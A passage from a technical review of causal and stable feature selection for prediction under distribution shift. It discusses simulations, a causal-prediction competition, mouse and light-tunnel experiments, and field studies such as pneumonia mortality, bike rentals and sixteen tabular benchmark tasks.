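\begin{aligned}
Y &:= P_1 + 0.8P_2 + 0.4\varepsilon_Y \\
U &:= 1.2Y + 0.5\varepsilon_U \\
T &:= 1.4Y + 0.55P_2 + 0.2\varepsilon_T \\
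W &:= 1.3T + 0.2\varepsilon_W
\end{aligned}
$$

where the noise terms have variance 1. The follower may add any amount between $-b$ and $b$ to $P_1$ and to $T$. A neural network plays the follower, and the team trained it either to maximize the leader's squared error or to minimize the average prediction.

The equations imply an error of 0.16 for a predictor that uses only the parents. Adding $U$ gives the stable blanket, with an error of 0.083, and using all five features gives 0.016. The follower cannot change the first two errors. A follower who wants low predictions from the five-feature predictor does best to lower $T$ by the full amount $b$, which raises that predictor's error to about $0.016 + 0.33b^2$.

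| Predictor | $b=0$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Stable blanket | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All features | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.35 |

The stable blanket becomes the better choice when $b$ exceeds 0.45, about a seventh of $T$'s standard deviation. In the running example, the break-even shift was 1.22, or 70% of the shifted feature's standard deviation. The threshold is lower here because $T$ follows the label more closely. It has very little noise, so the full predictor relies on it heavily, and a small shift greatly increases the error. The unstable features that predict the label best can therefore cause harm after the smallest shifts.

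In a nonlinear version, the leader learned each predictor from 50,000 cases instead of calculating it from the equations. The ranking was the same, but the errors of the two invariant predictors rose slightly with $b$. For the parents, the whole rise between $b = 0.25$ and $b = 1$ came from imperfect fitting, because the follower moved cases to regions where the fitted function was inaccurate. For the stable blanket, about 80% of the rise occurred because the follower mostly lowered $P_1$, which moved the label to values where $U$ is less informative about it.

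Comparing training sets of 1,000, 4,000 and 50,000 cases helped separate these problems from instability. The invariant predictors' errors became flatter as the training set grew, while the predictor that used all the features remained sensitive to the follower.

These games satisfy most of the theory's conditions. The graph is correct, there are no hidden variables, the label's mechanism is fixed, and no unshifted child of the label descends from a shifted one. They satisfy every condition except the worst-case theorem's assumption that followers can turn the label's shifted children into pure noise, because the follower's strength here is limited. So the full predictor does better when $b$ is small, even against an opponent.

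### Finding the subset from source data

Pfister and colleagues tested stabilized regression, which is not given a causal graph, on 1,000 random linear models, each with ten features, four of which shifted. Each model had five source domains of 250 cases each and ten target domains. The shifts changed only the averages of the noise terms, which lay between −1 and 1 in the source domains and between −10 and 10 in the target domains.

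In 542 of the 1,000 models, the stable blanket was the same as the Markov blanket, so there was no unstable feature to avoid. In these models, all the methods had similar accuracy except instrumental variables regression, which did somewhat worse. It is a linear method that protects against shifts of any size but gives noisier estimates. In the other 458 models, stabilized regression predicted best. Ordinary least squares and the lasso failed to generalize, as did anchor regression, which protects only against shifts of limited size. A larger simulation with 1,000 features and 100 cases per domain gave the same ranking, and the two blankets were the same in 643 of its 1,000 models.

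The tenfold increase in the shifts explains much of this advantage. In the running example, noise and source shifts of the same relative size correspond to $V = 4/3$. Pooled least squares then has an average error of 0.41 in new domains that resemble the source domains, compared with 0.50 for the stable blanket, but its average error rises to 4.5 in domains with the larger target shifts. The simulation therefore confirms that enforcing stability helps when future shifts are much larger than past ones, but it did not test whether it helps when they are similar in size.

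Magliacane and colleagues tested a target shift that differed from the training shift in kind as well as in size. They generated 200 random linear models with three variables, up to two hidden common causes and three domains. One domain was undisturbed, and the other two each had their own intervention. The label was missing in one of the disturbed domains, which was the target. Their method abstained unless its independence tests established that some subset of features was invariant. The comparison method chose the subset that gave a random forest, an average of many decision trees, the highest accuracy.

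With large interventions and 1,000 cases per domain, the method gave an answer for 121 of the 200 models and had lower errors on those than the comparison method. The advantage grew with the size of the interventions. When the team scaled all the interventions down to a tenth, their method did worse than ordinary feature selection. At that scale, a typical direct effect of the intervention was about one standard deviation of the noise, close to the break-even point of 1.22 in the running example. Accuracy was also low with only 100 cases per domain, because the independence tests made more mistakes.

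The method gave no answer for 40% of the models, and the comparison covers only the rest. Abstaining is a sensible response to uncertainty, but a user who needs a prediction for every case would need another method as a fallback. The simulation also assumes that the domain never affects the label directly. With three variables there are few subsets to choose from, and the implementation could handle only about seven on a laptop.

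The four sets of simulations differ in ways that affect how much each can support:

| Simulation | Source domains | Target shifts | Access to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subbaswamy and colleagues | 1 for surgery, 10 for the others | one coefficient, up to about 100 times its usual size | surgery only |
| Kühne and colleagues | undisturbed | chosen by an opponent, up to a limit | yes |
| Pfister and colleagues | 5 | same kind as in the source, up to 10 times larger | no |
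| Magliacane and colleagues | undisturbed plus one intervention | a different intervention, from weak to very strong | no |

Every test except the second surgery simulation keeps the label's mechanism fixed. None of the tests could show whether an analyst would correctly identify which mechanisms shift in a real problem.

### The Causation and Prediction Challenge

In most of these simulations, the people who proposed a method also designed its test. A public competition in 2008 separated the two roles. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes the competition's purpose as evaluating how well causal models predict the effects of interventions, such as giving a drug that nobody has yet administered. Entrants predicted a binary label and submitted the list of features they had used.

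*Causality challenge* (Guyon, 2008), the call for entries, describes several data sets that the organizers drew from real data or built to imitate it. Entrants could see the labels in the training data but not in the test data. An outside agent had set the values of some variables in the test data, so the training and test distributions differed.

In *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, Cawley (2008) tested causal feature selection on all the challenge's data sets, comparing it with non-causal selection and with using every feature. The predictor was ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients. The causal procedures did not significantly improve predictive accuracy, which Cawley called somewhat surprising.

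The theory suggests one possible reason, which is that undisturbed training data do not show which of the label's children someone will later manipulate. In the running example, suppose an agent replaces $X_2$ with random values from its usual range, chosen independently of the label.

| Features used | Error before manipulation | Error after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket (all three) | 1/3 | 1 |
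| Parents ($X_1$) | 1 | 1 |
| Stable blanket ($X_1$, $X_3$) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A procedure that finds the whole Markov blanket keeps the manipulated feature. A procedure that keeps only the parents does no better after the manipulation, because it discards the useful child along with the manipulated one. Only an analyst who knows which child to drop does better. Keeping the manipulated feature also does limited harm here, because its values stay within their usual range, whereas the simulated shifts above could move a feature far outside its range.

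This explanation is untested for the challenge data. Cawley's result also concerns one family of linear predictors, so another predictor might have gained more from causal selection. The result is still evidence against the claim that causal feature selection improves predictions whenever someone intervenes.

### Gene knockouts and diets in mice

Magliacane and colleagues also tested their method on blood measurements from 441 ordinary mice and from mutant mice that each had a single gene disabled, with about ten mutants for each of 13 genes. They chose 16 measurements and built 1,000 small prediction problems from them. Each problem used three measurements from the ordinary mice and the mutants for two genes. The method had to predict one of the three measurements for one group of mutants without using any values of that measurement from that group.

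The method abstained in 170 of the 1,000 problems. In the other 830, its errors were similar to those of ordinary feature selection. This result is much weaker than the simulated one, even though the shifts came from real interventions.

The small number of mutants may account for some of the difference. With ten mutants and 441 ordinary mice, the group averages must differ by about 0.9 standard deviations for a simple 5% test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Accuracy in the simulations was low even with 100 cases per domain. The 1,000 problems also reuse the same few hundred mice, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate experiments would.

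A knockout may also affect the label directly, though the method assumes it doesn't. That assumption is less plausible for blood measurements than for gene expression, because one gene may influence several blood measurements. Using only three measurements at a time makes it even less plausible. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the knockouts barely changed the relationships that ordinary feature selection used.

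Pfister and colleagues studied mice from 57 inbred strains, some on a low-fat diet and some on a high-fat diet. Diet was the domain, and the features were the amounts of different proteins or gene transcripts in the liver. In one analysis, they predicted the level of a protein that helps make cholesterol, using the levels of 3,938 other proteins as candidate features, measured in 315 samples.

The team wanted to find genes that work together, so they checked how many known members of a biological pathway each method ranked highly. In the cholesterol example, there were 15 other known members to find. They repeated the test for seven pathways, using each member in turn as the label, and scored each method by how many members it found before its tenth false positive.

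Stabilized regression did at least as well as its competitors in most cases, and clearly better for gene transcripts in the pathway that builds ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. The differences were smaller for protein levels, where simply ranking the proteins by their correlation with the label often performed very well.

This test measures how well the method recovers known pathway members. It does not measure whether predictions survive a change of diet, because both diets supplied training data and there was no third diet to test on. Pathway membership is also an imperfect substitute for invariance. A gene may belong to the same pathway as the label and still respond directly to diet, in which case a predictor meant for new diets should exclude it. Pfister and colleagues allow for this by plotting stable and unstable relationships on separate axes, which helps suggest hypotheses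 about genes.

### The light tunnel and its incomplete graph

The light tunnel lets experimenters control a shift while the rest of the system follows real physics. It contains a coloured lamp and three pairs of sensors, each pair with one infrared and one visible-light sensor. Kühne and colleagues generated each case in three steps:

1. A computer draws random settings for the lamp's red, green and blue light. The label is 1 if the first infrared sensor then reads above 12,500, and 0 otherwise.
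2. Depending on the label, the computer changes two things that affect only the third pair of sensors: the brightness of a small infrared light and the angle of a polarizing filter.
3. The tunnel takes a second round of measurements with the same lamp settings. The seven features are the three lamp settings and the readings of the second and third pairs of sensors.

The domains differ only in the rule for step 2, so the third pair of sensors are shifted children of the label. In one source domain, the computer leaves the infrared light and the filter alone. In the other two, when the label is 1, it raises the light by 8 or 20 units and turns the filter by 20 or 50 degrees. The light raises the third infrared reading and the filter lowers it. On balance, the reading is higher in the source data when the label is 1, so this sensor is a very useful feature there. Each source domain supplied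 10,000 cases.

The follower chose from a fixed list of 49 domains to minimize the average prediction. The team ordered the list by distance from a reference domain whose rule lay between those of two source domains, then allowed the follower only the nearest 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24. In 30 of the 49 domains, at least one of the two devices responds to the label in the opposite direction from its response in the source domains. Only the five mildest of these 30 domains were ever available to the follower, so the experiment did not include the most harmful shifts on the list.

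A published graph of the tunnel gives partial information about its causes and effects. If we assume that a missing arrow means no effect, the lamp settings are the only link between sensors at different positions, apart from the programmed changes to the third pair. The stable blanket is then the three lamp settings. The assumption also implies that sensors of the same type at different positions are independent given the lamp settings.

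The source data contradicted that implication. Tests at the 1% level rejected the independences in most of the source domains and in the pooled data. The creators of the tunnel had warned that a missing arrow does not rule out an effect or a hidden common cause. Kühne and colleagues added a hidden common cause, such as background light, to the graph, which brings the second pair of sensors into the stable blanket.

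Stabilized classification, their version of stabilized regression for binary labels, gave the same answer without a graph. Of the 128 possible subsets, only one was both stable across the three source domains and sufficiently predictive. It contained the lamp settings and the second pair of sensors.

The team compared five random-forest predictors on new measurements and plotted their squared errors:

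| Features | Basis for choosing them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp settings | partial graph, read literally | little affected by the follower, but less accurate than the larger subsets even in the reference domain |
| Lamp settings, second infrared sensor | intermediate subset for comparison | little affected by the follower |
| Lamp settings, second pair of sensors | graph with a hidden common cause | little affected by the follower; tied for lowest error with five or more candidate domains |
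| Subset found by stabilized classification | source data alone | same as the previous row |
| All seven | no selection | strongly affected by the follower; highest error with many candidate domains |

In two of the five nearest domains, none of which reverses a rule, the infrared light no longer responds to the label but the filter still does. This removes the effect that raised the third infrared reading when the label was 1 and leaves the effect that lowers it. This modest change was enough to give the stable predictor the lowest error.

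The incomplete graph made the predictor less accurate because it left out a useful connection to sensors that did not shift. The predictor was still stable. The computer sets the lamp at random, so no hidden variable can influence the settings, and they remain an invariant subset in both versions of the graph.

Other mistakes in a graph can increase the error much more. In the running example, an analyst who overlooks the arrow from $Y$ to $X_3$ uses only $X_1$ and has an error of 1 instead of 1/2, whatever the shift. An analyst who overlooks the arrow from $C$ to $X_2$ uses all three features, and the error has no upper limit. The equivalent in the tunnel would be a filter that also affected the second pair of sensors. The larger subset would then be unsafe, but the lamp settings alone would still be safe.

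The independence tests could detect the missing connection because it created a dependence in the source data. They did not identify its physical source, and the background light remains a hypothesis. A missing arrow from the domain node is harder to detect, because it shows up in the data only if the source domains already differ in that mechanism. Here the three source domains differed in the same two sensors that the follower could later manipulate, and they supplied 30,000 cases for a search over only seven features.

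## Natural shifts in surveys, hospitals and other field data

In field data, researchers don't control the shift and usually don't know which mechanisms changed. They can still train predictors in one hospital, region or season and test them in another. These comparisons support the theory much less than the simulations do, although the best-known example of an unstable feature comes from hospital records.

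### Asthma and pneumonia

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built and compared eight models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to help doctors decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. They trained the models on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project chose a model. On one data set, neural networks gave a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned the pattern mentioned earlier, that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern arose because asthmatic patients usually went straight to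 intensive care, and relying on it could have led to these patients being sent home. The neural networks had almost certainly learned it too, and nobody could inspect them for similar patterns, so the project used logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its asthma coefficient was easy to correct by hand.

A causal graph would have shown that the problem extends beyond one misleading feature. If the source domain is treatment in hospital and the target domain is treatment at home, the domain node in the earlier graph has an arrow into the care that patients receive. The features describe patients as they arrive, so they do not include that care. None of them lies on the path $C \to \text{care} \to \text{death}$, so no subset of them can block it. Every risk estimate learned from these patients therefore assumes hospital care, and any condition that led doctors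 to treat someone more aggressively will look less dangerous than it is. Caruana and colleagues suspect that this also happened with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which both appear to lower the risk.

Deleting asthma from the model would only partly fix the problem. An asthmatic patient would get the same risk estimate as a similar patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous without intensive care. Testing for invariance across hospitals might not have helped. The patients came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states (Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*), but if all those hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, asthma would have looked equally protective in each.

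This is a case history, and nobody compared outcomes under the corrected and uncorrected models. The explanation is also a judgement. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a member of the project recalls the doctors saying that the pattern was "probably" true and suggesting that people with asthma watch their breathing closely and seek care sooner. That habit does not depend on hospital policy, so part of the lower risk might persist at home. A readable rule and the doctors' own knowledge exposed the problem, without any formal graph.

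### Bicycle rentals by season

Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested graph surgery on the bicycle rental data described earlier, which contain 17,379 hourly records. They used the same label and the same four weather features, held out one season at a time, and trained on the other three seasons of the same year.

Nobody knows the true graph, so the team guessed one. In it, the season changes the mechanisms of temperature, humidity and wind speed, and unrecorded factors linked to time act as hidden common causes. If the guess is right, no feature subset is invariant, but surgery gives the predictor

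$$\hat Y = \sum_t E[Y \mid t, H, W, F]\;P(t \mid H, W)$$

where $t$ runs over temperatures, and $H$, $W$ and $F$ are humidity, wind speed and how warm the air felt. As in the front-door graph, the formula averages over one of the shifted features instead of using its measured value.

| Mean squared error | Least squares | Anchor regression | Subset search | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | **20.5** | 42.2 | 20.7 |
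| Year 1, season 2 | **23.2** | **23.2** | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **29.9** |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | **28.2** |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | **32.2** | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | **39.2** | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | **46.7** | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | **44.4** |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight seasons, and anchor regression was lowest or tied in the other five. Surgery's average error over the eight seasons was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for least squares and 33.5 for anchor regression. Surgery also had the highest error in the table, 54.8, a poor result for a method designed to limit the worst case.

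Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that surgery tends to beat least squares in seasons 3 and 4, where least squares has high errors, and they attribute this to surgery's stability. Surgery does win in three of those four cases, but the exception is the season in which least squares did worst. They also take the poor results of the subset search by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues as some support for their graph, which implies that there is no stable subset for the search to find. This support is weak, because a search that falls back on the average label will do badly whenever its test rejects too many subsets. The graph could also be wrong. If people are more willing to cycle in summer than in winter in the same weather, the season changes the label's mechanism, and this surgery predictor is not stable.

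Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, used the same rental data but treated each of 730 days as a domain. In each of five runs, they trained on four-fifths of the days and tested on the remaining block. Invariant causal prediction selected no features in any run, so it always predicted the average. Its error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for least squares on all four features. Two methods that adapt to each day did better. Zuo and Wang's own method, which chooses features for each day from that day's unlabelled weather data, had an error of 33.8. A predictor whose coefficients all vary with a summary of the day's weather had the lowest error, 30.4.

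The same adaptive methods barely improved on least squares on census data. Zuo and Wang predicted the logarithm of income across the US states and Puerto Rico, with errors of 0.614 for their method, 0.613 for the predictor with varying coefficients and 0.617 for least squares. These differences are small relative to the variation between groups of states. Letting every coefficient vary was also risky. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed one, the varying-coefficient predictor's error in Alaska rose to 24.1, compared with 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states.

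### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt ran a much larger comparison, on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most came from TableShift, a collection of data sets for studying distribution shift. For seven of the tasks, the table shows how the domains differ and how many features each selection contains.

| Task | Domains differ by | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
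|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | body mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| ASSISTments (school exercises) | school | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

No one knows the true graph for any of these tasks. Nastl and Hardt therefore sorted the features by hand, using published research and, for two hospital tasks, advice from a medical practitioner:

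- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the label and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- The arguably causal set contains all the causal features. It adds those that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly but not certainly affect it.
- A feature is anticausal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for.

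For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal, and so is health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

For each task and selection, Nastl and Hardt trained between 12 and 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each, about 42,000 models in all. Within each kind, they chose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back source data. They compared the selections on source-domain accuracy, target-domain accuracy, and the shift gap (target accuracy minus source accuracy). For each selection, they kept only the models that no other model beat on both accuracies.

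In all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both domains, to within the 95% confidence intervals. Models using the arguably causal features likewise did at least as well in every task as those using the smaller causal set. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

The shift gaps do not support the theory that causal predictors lose less accuracy when the domain changes, even if they start lower. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with the causal ones. It fell less with the causal features only for hospital mortality, and only because the model using them predicted the majority label. In 15 tasks, the gaps for all features and for the arguably causal ones were indistinguishable.

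Methods that search for invariance automatically could be trained on the eight tasks with enough source domains, but none improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features. One of these methods, invariant risk minimization, learns a transformation of the features for which the same linear predictor is best in every source domain.

Algorithms for learning causes from data usually returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction found parents in one of six tasks, and FCI in one of 14. The PC algorithm, which is related to FCI but assumes no hidden common causes, found them in four of 14. Some of the answers were implausible. For unemployment, PC returned occupation, a reasonable cause, but also the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is more likely to be a result of unemployment.

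Sorting features by hand can introduce mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained a further 468,000 models, mostly to check whether such mistakes would affect the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets for each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these subsets significantly outperformed the full set in the target domain.

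The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer an exercise correctly. Several subsets beat the full set at new schools, and all of them lacked the feature that records which skill the exercise tests, such as rounding. This feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the gain from dropping it does not support choosing causal features. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result, but schools may differ in how well they teach each skill. The label's mechanism would then differ between schools, and using the skill feature could make predictions worse at new schools even though it is a cause.

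### Why adding effects of the label helped

In the five tasks with anticausal features, those features alone predicted no better than a constant in the source domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the target domain. Yet adding them to the causal features raised target accuracy in all five. This result, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding, is expected in theory if the distribution of the label's causes changes between domains but the mechanisms that produce its effects stay the same.

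Suppose that in the running example the domain adds $m$ to $X_1$ and does not directly change $X_2$ or $X_3$. The average label rises by $m$, and a predictor that uses only the effect $X_3$ underestimates it by $m/3$. Its error is $2/3 + m^2/9$, or 1.67 when $m = 3$. The error is 1 using the cause $X_1$ alone and 1/2 using $X_1$ and $X_3$ together. Adding the effect to the cause improves the prediction even though the effect is unreliable by itself, because $\{X_1, X_3\}$ is invariant under this shift and $\{X_3\}$ is not.

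The five results are evidence against using only the label's parents as features, which the theory of the stable blanket does not support either. Nobody knows which mechanisms shifted in the five tasks, so the results do not show that this explanation is correct for any of them.

### Missing parents

The guarantee for causal features requires the data to contain all the label's parents, and the conservative selection almost certainly fails this. Its five features, out of 7,491, cannot include everything that determines whether an intensive care patient survives, and many causes, such as the severity of an illness, may appear in the records only through their effects.

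Zuo and Wang show how a missing parent can make a non-causal feature valuable. Let $P$ be a recorded cause of the label, $U$ an unrecorded one, and $X$ a feature that depends on both:

$$Y := P + U + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X := U - P + \varepsilon_X$$

$P$, $U$ and the noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Using $P$ alone gives an error of 2 in the source domain. Adding $X$ as a proxy for the missing parent $U$ gives the predictor $(3P + X)/2$, which has an error of 1.5 because $X + P$ is a noisy measurement of $U$.

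Whether to use the proxy depends on what shifts:

| Change in the target domain | Error from $P$ | Error from $P$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 |
| mean of $U$ rises by $\delta$ | $2 + \delta^2$ | $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ |
| extra noise in $X$ with variance $\delta^2$ | 2 | $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ |

If the missing parent shifts, the proxy helps more as the shift grows, because it reflects part of the change. No subset of the recorded features is invariant in this case, and the causal predictor is more fragile than the one that uses the proxy. The proxy does harm only if its own mechanism becomes much noisier, with $\delta$ above about 1.4.

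This explanation accounts for the weak performance of the causal features, the improvement from the arguably causal ones, and the further improvement from non-causal features. It is hard to confirm for any one task because it depends on causal parents that nobody recorded.

### Domains that change the label's mechanism

The guarantee also fails if the causal graph has an arrow from the domain to the label. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists expect this. In their example, smaller classes may improve teaching results in Tennessee but have much less effect in California.

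Some of the tasks violate the theory's assumptions by design. In the hypertension task, the source domain contains people with a lower body mass index, and the target domain contains people who are overweight or obese. Excess weight raises blood pressure, so the domain is a cause of the label. Features such as exercise also affect body mass index, although the theory requires that no variable in the system cause the domain. The unemployment task has the same problem, because its source domain contains people with more education and its target domain contains people without a high school diploma. Including the variable that defines the domain among the features does not solve this, because its target values never occur in the source data.

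When the label's mechanism shifts, neither the causal features nor the full set is guaranteed to be stable, and the more informative set may do better after the shift only because it was more accurate before it. Invariant causal prediction returned nothing in five of six tasks, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, since the method can return nothing for other reasons.

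### Shifts too mild to matter

Even with a correct graph, dropping a shifted feature helps only if the shift is large enough, as the running example showed. Nastl and Hardt found the same in their simulations, where causal features had the best target accuracy only after a strong shift.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) creates a shift in clinical data by adding an artificial correlation, then compares ordinary training with methods designed to carry over to new domains. These methods did significantly better only when the correlation was so extreme that an ordinary model relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, they remained far less accurate than a model trained without the artificial correlation. A real shift would have to be very damaging before these particular methods helped.

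Mild shifts probably explain part of the result in the 16 tasks, but we can't tell how much from the size of the accuracy drops. Accuracy can fall sharply even when every recorded effect of the label keeps its mechanism, because the target cases are harder or a missing parent has shifted. Measuring the relevant shift would require labelled target data and comparing each feature's mechanism in the two domains.

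### Reweighting and near-deterministic labels

Nastl and Hardt offer a theoretical reason to use every feature. They argue that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the lowest possible error in one domain also has the lowest possible error in the others, so a good enough model of the source domain would also be the right model for the others.

Whether this is true depends on what the weights may depend on. Suppose that the target distribution is

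$$P'(x, y) = w(x, y)\,P(x, y), \qquad w(x, y) > 0$$

For a label that is 0 or 1, the odds at given feature values become

$$\frac{P'(Y{=}1 \mid x)}{P'(Y{=}0 \mid x)} = \frac{w(x,1)}{w(x,0)} \cdot \frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid x)}{P(Y{=}0 \mid x)}$$

The best classifier chooses the more probable label, so it stays the same as long as the odds stay on the same side of 1. This is certain in two cases. If the weights depend only on the features, the first fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. If the features determine the label, each $x$ occurs with only one label, and positive weights cannot make it occur with the other.

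The claim does not hold in general. In the earlier symptom example, a patient with the symptom has odds of 9 to 1 of being ill in a clinic where half the patients are ill. Moving to a population where 1% are ill reweights the cases by label and divides the odds by 99, so the best guess changes from "ill" to "healthy". If the symptom had been nearly decisive, with odds of 999 to 1, the best guess would still have been "ill", although the probability of illness would have fallen from 99.9% to about 91%.

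If the weights depend only on the features, the shift is a covariate shift, so the full feature set is invariant and dropping features gains nothing. Applying this argument to the 16 tasks assumes that none of the features is unstable, which is the point in dispute. The argument also requires source and target cases to overlap, and they do not if a variable such as education both defines the domains and serves as a feature.

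Near-deterministic labels would make the argument more robust, but they cannot explain all 16 results. In the hypertension task, even the best models were right only about two-thirds of the time in the source domain. The roughly 97% accuracy in the unemployment task is not evidence of determinism either, because few people are unemployed, so always guessing "employed" is already very accurate.

Ordinary training would also rely little on unstable effects if the label's recorded parents nearly determined it. If the noise in $Y$ in the running example had variance 0.01 instead of 1, the best source predictor would give $X_2$ a weight of about 0.01 instead of 1/3, and a shift of 3 would hardly matter. But the causal features would then predict almost as well as the full set. In the seven tasks where they barely improved on a constant prediction, they clearly did not determine the label.

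### The comparison nobody made

Nastl and Hardt compared predictors that use all features with predictors that use only causal ones. In theory, the preferred set is the stable blanket, which also includes effects of the label whose mechanisms do not shift. Finding it would require drawing a graph for each task and marking the mechanisms that differ between, say, New England and the rest of the United States. Nastl and Hardt did not do this, so they did not test whether selecting features from a correctly marked graph works better than using all of them.

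The random subsets give only limited evidence on this question. If one feature did great harm, many random subsets without it would beat the full set, as happened with ASSISTments. No other task showed this pattern, so a single, very harmful feature is unlikely in those tasks. The study could easily have missed a smaller improvement, though. A task with 26 features has 67 million subsets, of which the study tried 500, and a random subset usually loses useful features along with any harmful one.

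Most of the theory's guarantees also concern the worst of many possible domains, whereas each task has only one target domain. A predictor can do better than another on the shift that occurred and still do worse on others that could have occurred. The 16 tasks are therefore limited evidence about worst-case risk, but they are still just as useful for judging how often unstable features do harm in data of this kind, and these features rarely did harm in the 16 tasks.

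### Whether the benchmarks could have shown a benefit

In many standard tests of distribution shift, models that are more accurate in the source domain are also more accurate in the target domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The 16 tasks show this pattern across feature selections. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that such data sets cannot be used to tell whether a model relies on harmful correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose this reliance, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited show the pattern.

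In the running example, the predictor with all three features, including the unstable one, has the lowest source error. With a shift of $c = 1$, its error is still lower than the stable blanket's (0.44 against 0.5). With $c = 3$, it does worse than even the parents alone. A benchmark containing only the milder shift would therefore favour the full set, no matter how many models were run on it.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays that had learned to look for the chest tube doctors insert after the diagnosis. It would miss untreated patients, and a test set in which most ill patients already had tubes would not reveal this. The audit that the article describes covers image datasets and one dataset of online comments, so its findings may not apply to surveys and hospital tables.

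The objection is a sound criticism of how researchers rank methods but a weaker defence of causal feature selection. If only data sets that break the pattern count as proper tests, ordinary data sets can never show that harmful correlations are rare, and practitioners need to know how rare they are. Nastl and Hardt therefore put the burden on proponents of causal methods to supply real data sets on which those methods succeed. A break in the pattern also does not reliably indicate an unstable feature. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* finds that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make source and target accuracy negatively correlated.

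Averages can also hide harm within a single target domain. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of target cases on which models with higher source accuracy are less accurate. They found coherent groups, some containing more than half of the target cases. Because the search selects cases that models with high source accuracy get wrong, it partly creates this negative relationship. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team separated out examples that are simply hard to classify, which reduces this problem. Nastl and Hardt reported accuracy for whole target domains, and a similar search of their tasks might find groups of people for whom the full feature set is the worse choice.

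A new data set may also share the old one's faults. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied models that answer questions about a text and relied on known shortcuts. Some data sets that researchers use as new domains exposed those shortcuts less well than an ordinary test on source data, partly because the same shortcuts also worked in the new data. The pneumonia records would have had this fault if every hospital had followed the same admission policy.

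Better tests would use events known to have changed a particular mechanism. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest natural interventions such as a pandemic, and Nastl and Hardt point to a change of computer system. In 2019, Nestor and colleagues published a study of such a change. They trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 to predict deaths in hospital, then tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its information system, which changed how it recorded measurements, and models that used the raw records became much less accurate. Models lost much less accuracy if experts had first grouped the different records of the same bodily quantity. This is a measured benefit, on field data, of knowing which mechanism is likely to change, but it came from redefining the features rather than dropping any clinical quantities.
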